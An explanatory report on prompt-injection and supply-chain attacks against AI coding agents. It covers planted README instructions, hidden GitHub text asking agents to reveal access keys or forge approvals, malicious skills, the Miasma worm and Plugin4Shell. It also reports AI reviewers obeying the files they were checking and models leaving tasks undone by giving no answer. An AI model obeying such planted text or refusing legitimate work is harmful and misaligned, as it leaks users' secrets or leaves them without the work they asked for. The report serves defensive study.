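In a simulation, four other models called a function that would have leaked data in 46% to 79% of trials. OpenDevin, a different agent, actually tried to send the file, but its isolated environment blocked outgoing traffic.

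The team also asked 15 people to review three READMEs each, and none of them identified a planted instruction as suspicious. About half of the 45 reviews mentioned nothing unusual, and another 40% complained only about grammar or odd phrasing. In the rest, the reader vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate but did not pick out the instruction.

Kao and colleagues asked participants to find sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, and did not mention security, to imitate the way developers normally read documentation. The result shows what people notice when they are not looking for an attack. Readers who had been warned would probably do better, but they might still miss a good deal, as Dhamija and colleagues' participants did even when looking for fake websites. The study also had only 15 readers, all from one European university. Even if nearly one reader in five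 could spot such an instruction, a group that small might by chance include none of them.

When asked directly whether a README was safe, some language models did better than the readers. GPT-4o flagged 90% of the files with a planted instruction and none of the harmless ones, but it flagged only 30% when the instruction was in a linked file. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed every attack. All these rates are multiples of 10%, so the researchers probably tested only a few files of each kind.

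### Hidden text on GitHub

Kao's team wrote its own attacks, but Nakibly and Babo looked for attacks that other people had written in their study *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026). They searched 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and comments for text that GitHub does not display to a person but that an agent receives in full. Two language models narrowed the results down, and the researchers then checked more than 5,000 items by hand.

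The search found 2,281 items with hidden text for AI agents, about 16 per million items searched. Only 43 of these were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | A note that one agent has taken on a task, so that others leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
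| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | A request not to fill in the part of a form meant for a person |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | An instruction to reveal access keys |

Between June and September 2026, the rate of hidden text for agents in new issues and pull requests more than doubled, mostly because more projects were using it harmlessly to coordinate their own agents. Attacks showed no clear trend. But when a project's agents routinely act on hidden notes, an attacker who can comment on the project can post a note in the same format. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check, which would be the most useful to forge. They had not seen anyone copy a project's real notes.

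Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets such as access keys. Another 16 tried to get an agent to do the attacker a favour, and 11 of those came from a single account that wanted agents to promote its projects. The remaining eight tried to falsify an agent's verdict, for example by claiming somebody had already checked an issue. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic.

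Some of the attackers were probably security researchers, because six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to show that an attack has worked. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks because real attackers can use the same services, and the victim cannot tell the difference. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online for any agent to read.

The researchers also checked the READMEs of the two million most popular projects. They found hidden text for agents in 107 projects and attacks in four. Those four contained two distinct attacks, each in an original project and a renamed copy. In one attack, the project's own lead developer had added instructions for visitors' agents to buy digital tokens. A search of 250,000 newly created projects found no attacks.

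Templates complicated the count because GitHub copies the text of a project's template into each new issue or pull request. Of the 13,141 items that the second language model kept as possible findings, 60% contained only template text, posted under the name of a contributor who had not written it and probably never saw it. The examples in the study are harmless. One template asks any agent filling it in to name its tool and model, and the agent did so in the pull request that the researchers examined. A template author's instructions can therefore reach a stranger's agent through the contributor.

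To see whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave them to five models playing the kind of agent that each attacker had targeted. The tools were simulated, so no commands ran. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out a planted instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%). Seven of those eight were aimed at agents that sort new issues. Developers are likely to choose a small, fast model for that job because the agent has to run on every issue.

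Opus gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases and Sonnet gave none in 16, which blocked the attack but left the user's task undone. Removing the hidden text before the model saw it stopped every attack, but would also remove the notes that projects write for their own agents.

### Why the results differ

Attacks succeeded 85% of the time in one study and 0% of the time against four models in the other, partly because the models in the second study were newer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, while all five models in the GitHub study came out in 2026, after companies had put more work into resisting planted instructions.

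The tasks also differed. An agent installing software has to follow the README, which contains the installation steps, whereas an agent labelling a bug report has no good reason to run a command it finds there. Many of the GitHub attacks were also blunt, and several were disguised as urgent system messages. If Ye and colleagues are right that models mostly recognise familiar attack patterns, these attacks were easier to reject. Kao's team wrote instructions that fitted the setup, tried several phrasings and kept the most effective one for the later tests.

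Kao's 85% applies only once a README contains a harmful instruction, so it doesn't conflict with the rarity of attacks on GitHub. The GitHub study counted only hidden text, so it would have missed visible instructions like Kao's and doesn't show how rare such READMEs are. It also left out instruction files. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), which Nakibly and Babo cite, tested those and similar files in AI coding editors and reported success rates of up to 84%, though again on older models.

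Neither team ran the other's attacks, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from better models and how much from easier attacks. The GitHub study therefore doesn't show that current models would refuse a plausible setup step.

### Attacks and field tests in 2026

The largest real attack, by a worm called Miasma, relied on settings rather than text. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself. iThome's *Miasma蠕蟲原始碼外洩，供應鏈攻擊工具包現身GitHub* traces Miasma to Shai-Hulud, an earlier worm whose source code a criminal group had released in May 2026. On June 1, Miasma infected 32 of Red Hat's official software packages within 72 seconds. On June 5, it used a Microsoft contributor's hijacked account to enter one of Microsoft's projects on GitHub.

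The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* reports that copying an affected project and opening it in a coding agent was enough to run the worm. The worm then stole the developer's passwords and access keys and used them to add itself to every project the developer could change. The next person to copy one of those projects would get the worm from someone they had good reason to trust.

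SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that the Miasma worm used seven settings files to start itself, so it did not need to persuade a language model of anything. The files belonged to Claude Code, Gemini, two editors and three package managers. Coding agents gave an old kind of malware new places to start, but a developer who used no AI could also have set the worm off.

404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reported that Microsoft took more than 70 of its projects offline. Some of them may not have been infected. GitHub contained the attack within 105 seconds, according to a malware-analysis site that The Next Web cites. In a statement in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, Microsoft said it had restored all the projects after a review and notified a small number of customers who might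 have downloaded affected content. By June 9, the worm's source code had appeared on GitHub, where other criminals could adapt it.

Later that month, Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated an attack that left almost nothing for a scanner to find. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a project that looked like an ordinary Python program. Claude Code installed it, hit a routine error and ran the fix the project suggested. The fix fetched a command from outside the project and ran it, which gave the researchers control of the computer under the developer's account. The harmful command was never in the project's files, so reading them all would not have revealed it. The demonstration proves that the attack is possible but does not measure how often it succeeds.

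In this case the agent chose to run the step, which was reasonable given the information it had. A human developer who hit the same error might well have run it too.

An instruction written in good faith can also become dangerous later. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt on their websites to help AI agents find their documentation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on an Israeli startup that searched 6,214 sites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of the sites, the files pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered, so anyone could have registered one and put malware there.

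The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted their server. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had installed one. A few dozen more followed, and the records showed that coding agents including Claude, Codex and Hermes were involved. The researchers could not count the agents that read a file and installed nothing, so they could not calculate a success rate. The test does show that agents on company networks install software because a document names it, even when nobody has planted a malicious instruction.

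In the most disputed case, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported on October 22, 2026, that a coding agent on a customer's computer had tried to install a known malicious package. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The firm's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* adds that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the harmful step near the end. In the firm's own tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. This is another reason not to assume that current agents reject planted instructions, at least those in files they are supposed to obey.

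Forever Security showed that a website can save a file of its choosing to a visitor's Downloads folder without a click. Its headline presents this as something attackers are already doing, but the evidence for that is one file of unknown origin. KIberblick also points out that the firm sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures, including its claim that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers would be exposed if attackers adopted the method.

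Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. AutoRun also worked as designed, but Microsoft still restricted it. Agents could be restricted in a similar way, for example by having them ignore instruction files in any folder that websites can write to. For now, *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) advises people never to start an agent in such a folder and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

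### Who checks instruction files

Automatic tests catch many mistakes in code, but no comparable test exists for a sentence of advice to an agent, so the main safeguard is other programmers reviewing the change before they accept it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that added or changed instruction files in popular GitHub projects. In about 72% of them, nobody raised a substantive point about the instruction file. The sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the share of instruction file changes that get no substantive review is probably higher across GitHub.

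The files are easy to overlook. In 69% of cases the instruction file came with other changes, usually to code, and reviewers often discussed the code and ignored the instructions. Two-thirds of the pull requests added instructions without changing or removing existing ones, typically in a new file, so the reviewer had no earlier version to compare. AI had written or helped to write at least a third.

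Human reviewers most often pointed out that something was missing, which made up 24.6% of their comments and 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments. AI reviewers concentrated on spelling and layout, which made up 19.0% of their comments and 2.8% of the human reviewers'. Security concerns made up under 2% of comments in both groups.

Yang and colleagues then gave three AI reviewers the full projects and checked how many of the 1,912 valid concerns from human reviewers the AI reviewers also raised. OpenCode found 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%, and all three together found 6.9%. The human reviewers had raised 38 concerns about security, such as permissions that would let an agent read secret files. OpenCode and Claude Code each found one of the 38, and Codex found none.

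The scoring was strict and gave no credit for good points that the human reviewers had missed, so the AI reviews may be more useful than these rates suggest. The models that wrote them, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, are also no longer the newest. Nearly all the concerns were about ordinary mistakes, so the study doesn't measure how well anyone would detect a planted attack. It shows that most instruction files enter a project with little scrutiny.

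AI reviewers also have trouble with these files because a coding agent automatically reads a project's instruction file as guidance, even when its task is to review that file. Yang and colleagues saw several cases in which the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to check. A malicious file could exploit this by telling the reviewer to approve it.

This matters for Google's advice, because Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend that a dedicated automated scanner check instruction files for harmful intent before a project accepts them. Google's tool did flag files that antivirus programs had missed. But they present selected examples from a product that Google sells, and do not report how many harmful files the tool misses or how many harmless ones it flags.

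### Office and design templates

All these cases involve software projects. People also download templates for letters, spreadsheets, presentations and posters, and a workplace assistant may later read the files they make with them. None of the studies above tested such a template. The closest published attack is Måløy's on Copilot, but it used ordinary Word documents. The research on coding agents did not look for attacks through office or design templates, so it remains unclear whether anyone has published one.

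## Plugins and skills that users install

People install a skill so that their agent will follow somebody else's instructions for a task, such as designing a web page, sorting expenses or trading cryptocurrency. An attacker who persuades someone to install a harmful skill doesn't have to trick the agent into treating data as instructions, because the agent is supposed to follow the skill.

### What a skill contains and what installing it grants

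A skill is a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md, which contains the skill's name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold small programs and reference documents. According to Zavodchik, a researcher at the security company Akamai, the agent loads only the description at first and reads the rest when a task requires it. This saves room in the model's input, but it also means the agent may first read a harmful passage weeks after the person installed the skill.

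A plugin is a larger package that can combine several skills with ready-made commands, settings and connections to outside tools.

According to *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an installed skill can usually access everything the user can on the computer, with little or no further confirmation. That can include private files, saved passwords and access keys. A phone app, by contrast, has to ask before it uses the camera or contacts. The harm can come from a program in the skill's folder or from its written instructions. One real skill offered to do basic arithmetic, but its calculation program gave an outsider control of the user's computer.

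### Why a skill has more authority than a web page

An agent receives a web page as a tool result, and companies train models not to obey commands in tool results. A skill, however, reaches the model as guidance that the user has chosen. The agent gives it roughly the same authority as the user's own request, according to The Hacker News (2026). Ye and colleagues studied models that misjudge where text came from. With a harmful skill, the model can identify the source correctly and still do damage, because the user mistakenly trusted that source.

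A model can still refuse a plainly harmful instruction, but a harmful step in a skill can look like ordinary setup because legitimate skills often require an agent or its user to install a program or enter an access key. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" with instructions for users to download and run an outside program before using it. The program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The skill itself contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it.

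Tool descriptions can carry attacks in a similar way. When a user connects an agent to a server through the Model Context Protocol, the server sends a description of each tool it offers, such as a weather forecast or a calendar search. The agent's software adds these descriptions to the model's input so that the model can select the right tool. Whoever runs the server writes the descriptions and can change them later, and many users see only the tool's name. A harmful description could therefore influence an agent even if the agent never uses the tool.

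Liu and colleagues left these servers out of their study because the servers' code runs on separately managed machines, while a skill's code runs on the user's own computer. The figures below therefore cover only skills.

### How many skills are malicious

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading harmful skills in bulk to ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious software, found 28 published between January 27 and 29 and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. The skills looked like cryptocurrency trading tools but stole passwords and wallet keys.

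Several teams counted malicious skills that winter, and ESET, an antivirus company, followed with a larger count covering the first half of the year. The share of skills they called malicious ranges from 0.16% to about 12%.

| Who counted | Skills examined | Called malicious | Share | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two directories of skills on GitHub | 157 | 0.16% | Ran suspicious skills, then reviewed them by hand |
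| Snyk | 3,984 from ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% | Confirmed by hand, but did not check every flagged skill |
| Koi | 2,857, all those on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% | Audit of the marketplace |
| ESET | About 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% | The company's own analysis |

The Snyk figures come from *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, February 5, 2026). The Koi figures come from Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026), and the ESET figures come from Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Snyk, Koi and ESET all sell security products.

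In the strictest test, Liu and colleagues first searched all 98,380 skills for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads saved passwords, and had a language model look for harmful instructions in the text. They then ran each of the 4,287 flagged skills in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and recorded what it did. Of these skills, 762 behaved suspiciously, and the team confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 27 of those flagged.

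The real number is probably higher, because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. It also stopped each run after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to attack would have looked harmless.

Many reports use much looser definitions. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, and a Cisco scanner that rated 10.7% as critical. Such figures include honest mistakes, such as an access key left in a file. Snyk's scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 of 3,984 skills, or 13.4%. People often quote that figure beside the much smaller number of skills that the researchers confirmed as malicious.

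The samples also differ. Liu's team collected its skills in January, mostly before the wave of uploads to ClawHub, from directories that list what is on GitHub. Koi and Snyk looked at ClawHub during that wave. Koi's confirmed count was 341 and Snyk's was 76, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk had not had time to check every skill their scanner flagged. The 13.4% they flagged is close to Koi's 11.9%, so unfinished checking may explain much of the difference.

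Copies inflate the counts too. Koi found 341 malicious skills, of which 335 appeared to belong to one campaign. VirusTotal found 314 from a single publisher on ClawHub, and one attacker was behind 54.1% of the skills that Liu's team confirmed as malicious. Uploading the same harmful skill under 300 names greatly raises a marketplace's share of malicious skills but may not reach more victims. The February counts probably also overlap heavily, so their sum would overstate the total.

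By February 2, VirusTotal had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills. Hundreds had malicious characteristics, though the company said some of these were only badly made. Three days later, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described skills that installed malware and others that changed how an agent would behave in later sessions. By October the series had covered 35,878 skills, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). These skills had been submitted for analysis, so the mix may differ from what users find in a marketplace.

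These rates don't measure a given user's chance of installing something harmful, because people don't pick skills at random. When Snyk scanned the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, a directory run by the web-hosting company Vercel, it found no critical problems. By July, malicious skills were on the directory's list of trending downloads, so choosing a popular skill was a less reliable precaution than it had seemed in February.

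### How people come to choose a harmful skill

The July skills imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the attacker set up a GitHub organisation with almost the same name as the real one and copied the whole project, including its skills and documentation. A user who started from Paperclip's website would probably have reached the genuine version, but someone searching a directory would have seen both names in the same list.

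The most prolific attacker Liu describes also imitated known brands and used a template to produce one skill after another. In February, attackers on ClawHub relied on familiar purposes and convincing documentation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares the method to ClickFix because the victim runs the harmful step, believing it is part of the setup.

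A copied skill can also work as expected. The Paperclip skills began as unchanged copies of real ones, so early users had no reason to complain, much like users of the working recipe manager that Trend Micro described.

People also judge skills by popularity, using the stars that GitHub users give a project or the install counts shown in directories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts, and they saw high counts on malicious skills that were later removed. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* reports that some of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub in early 2026 were malware.

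Recommendations come from adverts, trending lists and other software. Some of the fake Paperclip skills directed the agent to other skills in the same family. AI assistants can also make harmful recommendations. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes a break-in reported by the security firm Mandiant, in which an attacker took over a coding assistant's session and the assistant recommended a malicious package. This was an ordinary software package, not a skill, but a developer used to taking the assistant's advice on packages might well take it on skills too.

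Many of the people choosing which skills to install are not programmers. According to Expert Insights, employees install skills to work faster, and most companies' security teams don't know which ones are in use.

### What 1.7 million installs does and does not show

When Vercel removed the family of fake Paperclip skills on August 2, 2026, its directory showed more than 1.7 million installs for them. The number appeared in headlines, but Zenity Labs states that it isn't a count of people and that nobody knows how many victims there were.

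The total adds together the install counts of several related skills. Some of those counts were nearly 300,000 each, as one would expect if many people had installed the whole set together. In that case, the set was installed perhaps 300,000 times. The number of people could be lower still, because someone who installs the same skill on three computers is counted three times, and automated systems may reinstall it each time they run. Attackers can also inflate such counts, though Zenity doesn't report that this attacker did.

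An install also doesn't prove that the skill harmed anyone. The family's skills were clean when they first appeared in the directory on July 5. The attacker made them harmful on July 11, when six of them together showed 46,600 installs and the family reached eighth place on the trending list. After that, an agent reached the harmful step only if it had to install or start Paperclip. When it did, the malware searched for secrets such as access keys and cloud passwords and sent them to the attacker. Zenity tells defenders to treat a computer as compromised only if the malicious program ran there, and to investigate every other installation.

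Judging by the counter, a very large number of agents probably had access to these instructions, and the high ranking must have brought in more users. But popularity is weak evidence of safety, since these skills began building their reputation before they became harmful.

In a separate announcement, Zenity (2026) reported another malicious skill with more than 250,000 installs. It had gone undetected for several months and become one of the 150 most popular skills in its directory. The company's researchers found dozens of malicious skills, including one containing instructions for the agent to reinstall it if the user deleted it. Zenity also used the announcement to launch its own skill-checking service, which is free, although the company sells other protection for agents.

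### When a skill changes after the review

An agent may use a skill for months after a reviewer examines it. During that time, the author can change the skill, as the Paperclip attacker did, or something outside the package that the skill depends on.

The security company AIR tested the second possibility on real users and published the results in June 2026. Its skill offered to use a Google design tool to build landing pages, the pages that visitors reach from an advert. AIR submitted it to a collection of skills that had about 36,000 stars on GitHub. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared under the collection's well-known name. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

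The skill sent agents to an outside web page for part of its instructions. The page was harmless during the review, but AIR rewrote it after people had installed the skill. Agents that followed the new version sent their users' email addresses to AIR. The test did nothing else, but a criminal could have used the same access to read files or take control of the computer.

Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, had cleared the skill. They examined the files in the package, which contained nothing harmful. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the public records on GitHub and found the file still available there on September 23. He points out that an honest author could have written almost the same instructions.

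AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. In principle this is a better measure than a download count, because it includes only agents that carried out the new instruction, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure. The Hacker News notes that AIR was about to launch a managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the same article. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, praises the company in *Partnering with Air* for finding weaknesses, publishing them and then releasing products that close them.

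There is better evidence for the weakness than for the number. The Hacker News reports that, three weeks before AIR published, the security firm Trail of Bits got its own test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used on skills.sh. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that skills that fetch outside material are risky, because the material can change after someone has checked the skill.

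Estimates of how many skills depend on outside material vary. Snyk's scanner found that 2.9% of skills on ClawHub loaded code or instructions from elsewhere while running. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of these are probably legitimate, because it makes sense for a skill for a fast-changing product to load the latest documentation. But their users still depend on whoever controls the outside page, now and in the future.

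### Plugin4Shell and the limits of version pinning

Version pinning is the usual protection against a package that changes after review. The marketplace records which version it approved, and the agent installs only that version. Each version of a project on GitHub has an identifying code calculated from its contents. If anyone alters the contents, the code no longer matches, so software can check that it has received the approved version.

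In September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents asked for the approved version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's project on GitHub could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so the new code could replace a harmless plugin that a user had installed long before, without any action by the user.

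AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that a marketplace cannot make up for a check that the agent fails to make, so the agents' makers had to fix the flaw and users have to update the agent itself. Trent reports that AIR told the companies in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for the Copilot program that runs on users' computers when AIR published. Google retired Gemini CLI without fixing it and directed users to its newer product, Antigravity, so anyone still using Gemini CLI remains exposed.

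AIR's headline claim that the flaw affected millions of agents reflects how widely people use the four products, not how many agents were attacked. AIR's working demonstrations showed that the flaw was real, but exploiting it required control of a plugin that people had already installed or that a marketplace had accepted. An attacker could gain that control by publishing a useful plugin and waiting, or by taking over another developer's account, as the Miasma worm did with a Microsoft contributor's.

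Effective pinning would have kept the July 11 change from reaching people who had approved the clean Paperclip skills. It would not have stopped AIR's June test, because the skill's own files never changed. Pinning also delays legitimate fixes, since users stay on the old version until someone approves the new one.

### What the marketplaces changed

ClawHub made the clearest changes. After the February reports, it began checking skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Penligent, another security company, says the VirusTotal check lets ClawHub approve skills that look harmless, put warnings on suspicious ones and block malicious ones. It also says ClawHub rescans active skills daily and shows the results on each skill's page.

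The daily scans should help when an author changes the skill itself. They are less useful when the change is on a page the skill links to, unless the scanner also follows the links. Zenity's service instead runs the skill with a real agent in an isolated environment to see what it does. This can catch instructions that come from outside the skill, but only if they are already harmful on the day of the test.

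There is little evidence of how much the scanning has helped. Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Attackers had uploaded hundreds in one week of winter, so the much smaller number fits the view that scanning stops crude mass uploads. But Unit 42 may have missed other malicious skills, and the winter campaign might have ended anyway once researchers had exposed it.

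In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count by the security firm Acronis. Most of the skills counted may come from the February wave, so the total doesn't show whether attackers kept uploading harmful skills after ClawHub began scanning. Judging the scanning would require knowing how many harmful skills people tried to publish and how many ClawHub blocked.

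In July the Paperclip attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. An outside researcher and an Amazon security service reported the first less than two hours after it appeared, and the same researcher reported the second within an hour. But the attacker's harmful skills, which stole the same kinds of secrets, stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. PyPI's operators have had many more years of attacks to learn from. The malware there was also in program code, which existing tools are designed to examine, while the malware in the skills was in written setup instructions.

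Marketplaces usually act quickly once someone reports a skill. Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu's team reported, 147 were gone within 30 days. However, eight of the 76 that Snyk identified were still available on the day it published its findings in February.

Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove it from the computers of people who already installed it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* tells these users to delete the skill themselves, which they can only do if they hear about the problem. Deleting it may not be enough, because some skills write instructions into the agent's long-term memory. ThreatDown warns that these instructions can stay there indefinitely after the skill is deleted, so the owner has to check the memory files too.

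## When the user requests, approves or overlooks the harmful step

A user can also trigger the harm directly, by asking an agent to run an attachment or follow a setup guide that only looks safe. The agent might refuse, and if it doesn't, the user might notice something wrong when the agent asks for permission or reports its results. Researchers have tested both safeguards and found that they often fail.

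### When an ordinary request leads to harm

Ding and colleagues sorted their 300 innocent requests into 12 categories. The danger came from the agent's surroundings in 159 tasks and from the agent's own actions in the other 141. Opening a phishing page did not count as harm unless the agent then did something like submit the user's details. The table shows how often two Claude models from 2025 took the harmful action in at least one of three runs.

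| Type of task | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login pages | 64 | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Misleading pop-ups | 50 | 94.0% | 44.0% |
| Leaking private data | 25 | 92.0% | 44.0% |
| Running malware | 32 | 50.0% | 28.1% |
| Harmful code in a software project | 13 | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| All 12 categories | 300 | 73.0% | 48.0% |

The freely available models in the test never refused a task.

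The user's request makes the agent less cautious partly because of when the agent checks for danger. When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, after seeing the request and the opening screen. An innocent request usually passes that check, and the danger often appears later, when the agent is already working and rarely reconsiders.

The agents also relied on signs of legitimacy instead of inspecting what they ran. In the software projects, both models read the README and ran the setup scripts it recommended without looking at the code. Opus was more careful with scripts attached to emails, opening some of them first and finding names inside that revealed their purpose. A tidy project with a well-written README seems to have removed that caution.

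Dividing a task into steps made harmful behaviour more common. Some systems use one model to plan and another to operate the computer, and in one such system the overall rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose to 92.7%. Ding and colleagues then retested 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone. It carried out the harmful action in 27.9% of them when given the original request again, but in 79.1% when given the planner's list of steps. Each step looked harmless, and the list no longer made the user's goal clear. A user who copies steps from a setup guide into an agent might also make it less likely to refuse, though the team did not test this.

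### Whether an agent is harder to fool than its user

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasive messages, such as prize draws and urgent notices, could get web-browsing agents to do something risky. They built 500 tasks around shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email, and put one of these messages on each page. They tested five open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, and the attack worked in 67.5% of trials on average.

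The agents granted unnecessary permissions, such as access to a camera, in 80.9% of trials. They gave away personal details, such as a home address, in 72.0% and downloaded untrusted files in 69.9%. They gave away sensitive data, such as bank card numbers, least often, in 56.4%, because the model refused these requests more often. Its safety training apparently covered obvious secrets better than permissions. Each type had the same number of tasks, yet the four rates average nearly 70% rather than 67.5%, so differences of a few points mean little.

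Messages succeeded more often when they looked like another step in the task (76.0% of trials) or seemed to come from a trusted organisation or person (75.8%) than when they stressed urgency (62.6%). Clear limits in the user's request helped but did not reliably prevent the attack. It still worked in about 54% of trials when the request conflicted with the risky action, for example by ruling out downloads, compared with above 70% when the request left room for the action.

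No people took part in this test, so it can't show whether a user would have done better. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models resist some attacks much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run, with 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. With approval prompts switched off and no extra safeguards, attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of trials against the newest Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks were planted instructions, though, and a harmful step that the user has asked for is harder to refuse because it matches what the user wants.

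### Whether people notice that an agent has misled them

When an attack fools the agent, the user still sees the result. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent's help, such as choosing a candidate, planning a trip or answering email. Each person worked through three of nine scenarios, and in all of them the researchers had tampered with what the agent read, remembered or did. In one, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, without mentioning an attack.

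Participants received one of three kinds of warning. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something unusual and 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. With a small reminder beside every answer, 20.0% noticed something unusual. With an alert that stopped the work until the person acknowledged it, 25.0% noticed something unusual and 17.2% correctly described the attack. Even these low rates of noticing are overestimates, because they include participants who answered "unsure".

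The exact percentages are uncertain. The paper's text gives groups of about 100 people, but its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The paper also reports that 85 people, or 28% of all participants, noticed an attack, so the lower rates may be per task rather than per person. The ranking of the three warnings is probably right, since the more intrusive ones did better on every measure.

The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. Detection rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in travel planning, where checking meant comparing many details. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, in a test where the researchers had planted every attack. A real product might lack this advantage because it would first have to detect the attack.

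Warnings could also backfire, because people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the reminders or alerts. Some took them as a sign of a well-protected system. Technical expertise seems to have given little protection, much as the README study's readers missed every planted instruction. With the single notice, only about five of 69 experts and 11 of 114 other people noticed anything. Li and colleagues argue that experts are easier to deceive, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

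### What an approval prompt shows

Many agents ask for approval before they run a command, change a file or connect to an outside service. The user may then be the only one who can stop an attack, but the approval prompt often gives too little information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some of these commands were long and hard to read, while others were short and looked routine but ran a script whose contents the prompt did not show.

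An approval prompt also rarely shows where a command came from. An agent may propose running a script because the user's request requires it or because it read a recommendation in a stranger's README, and the command looks the same in both cases. To tell which, the user would have to open the script and trace the instruction back to its source, which takes longer than doing the step by hand.

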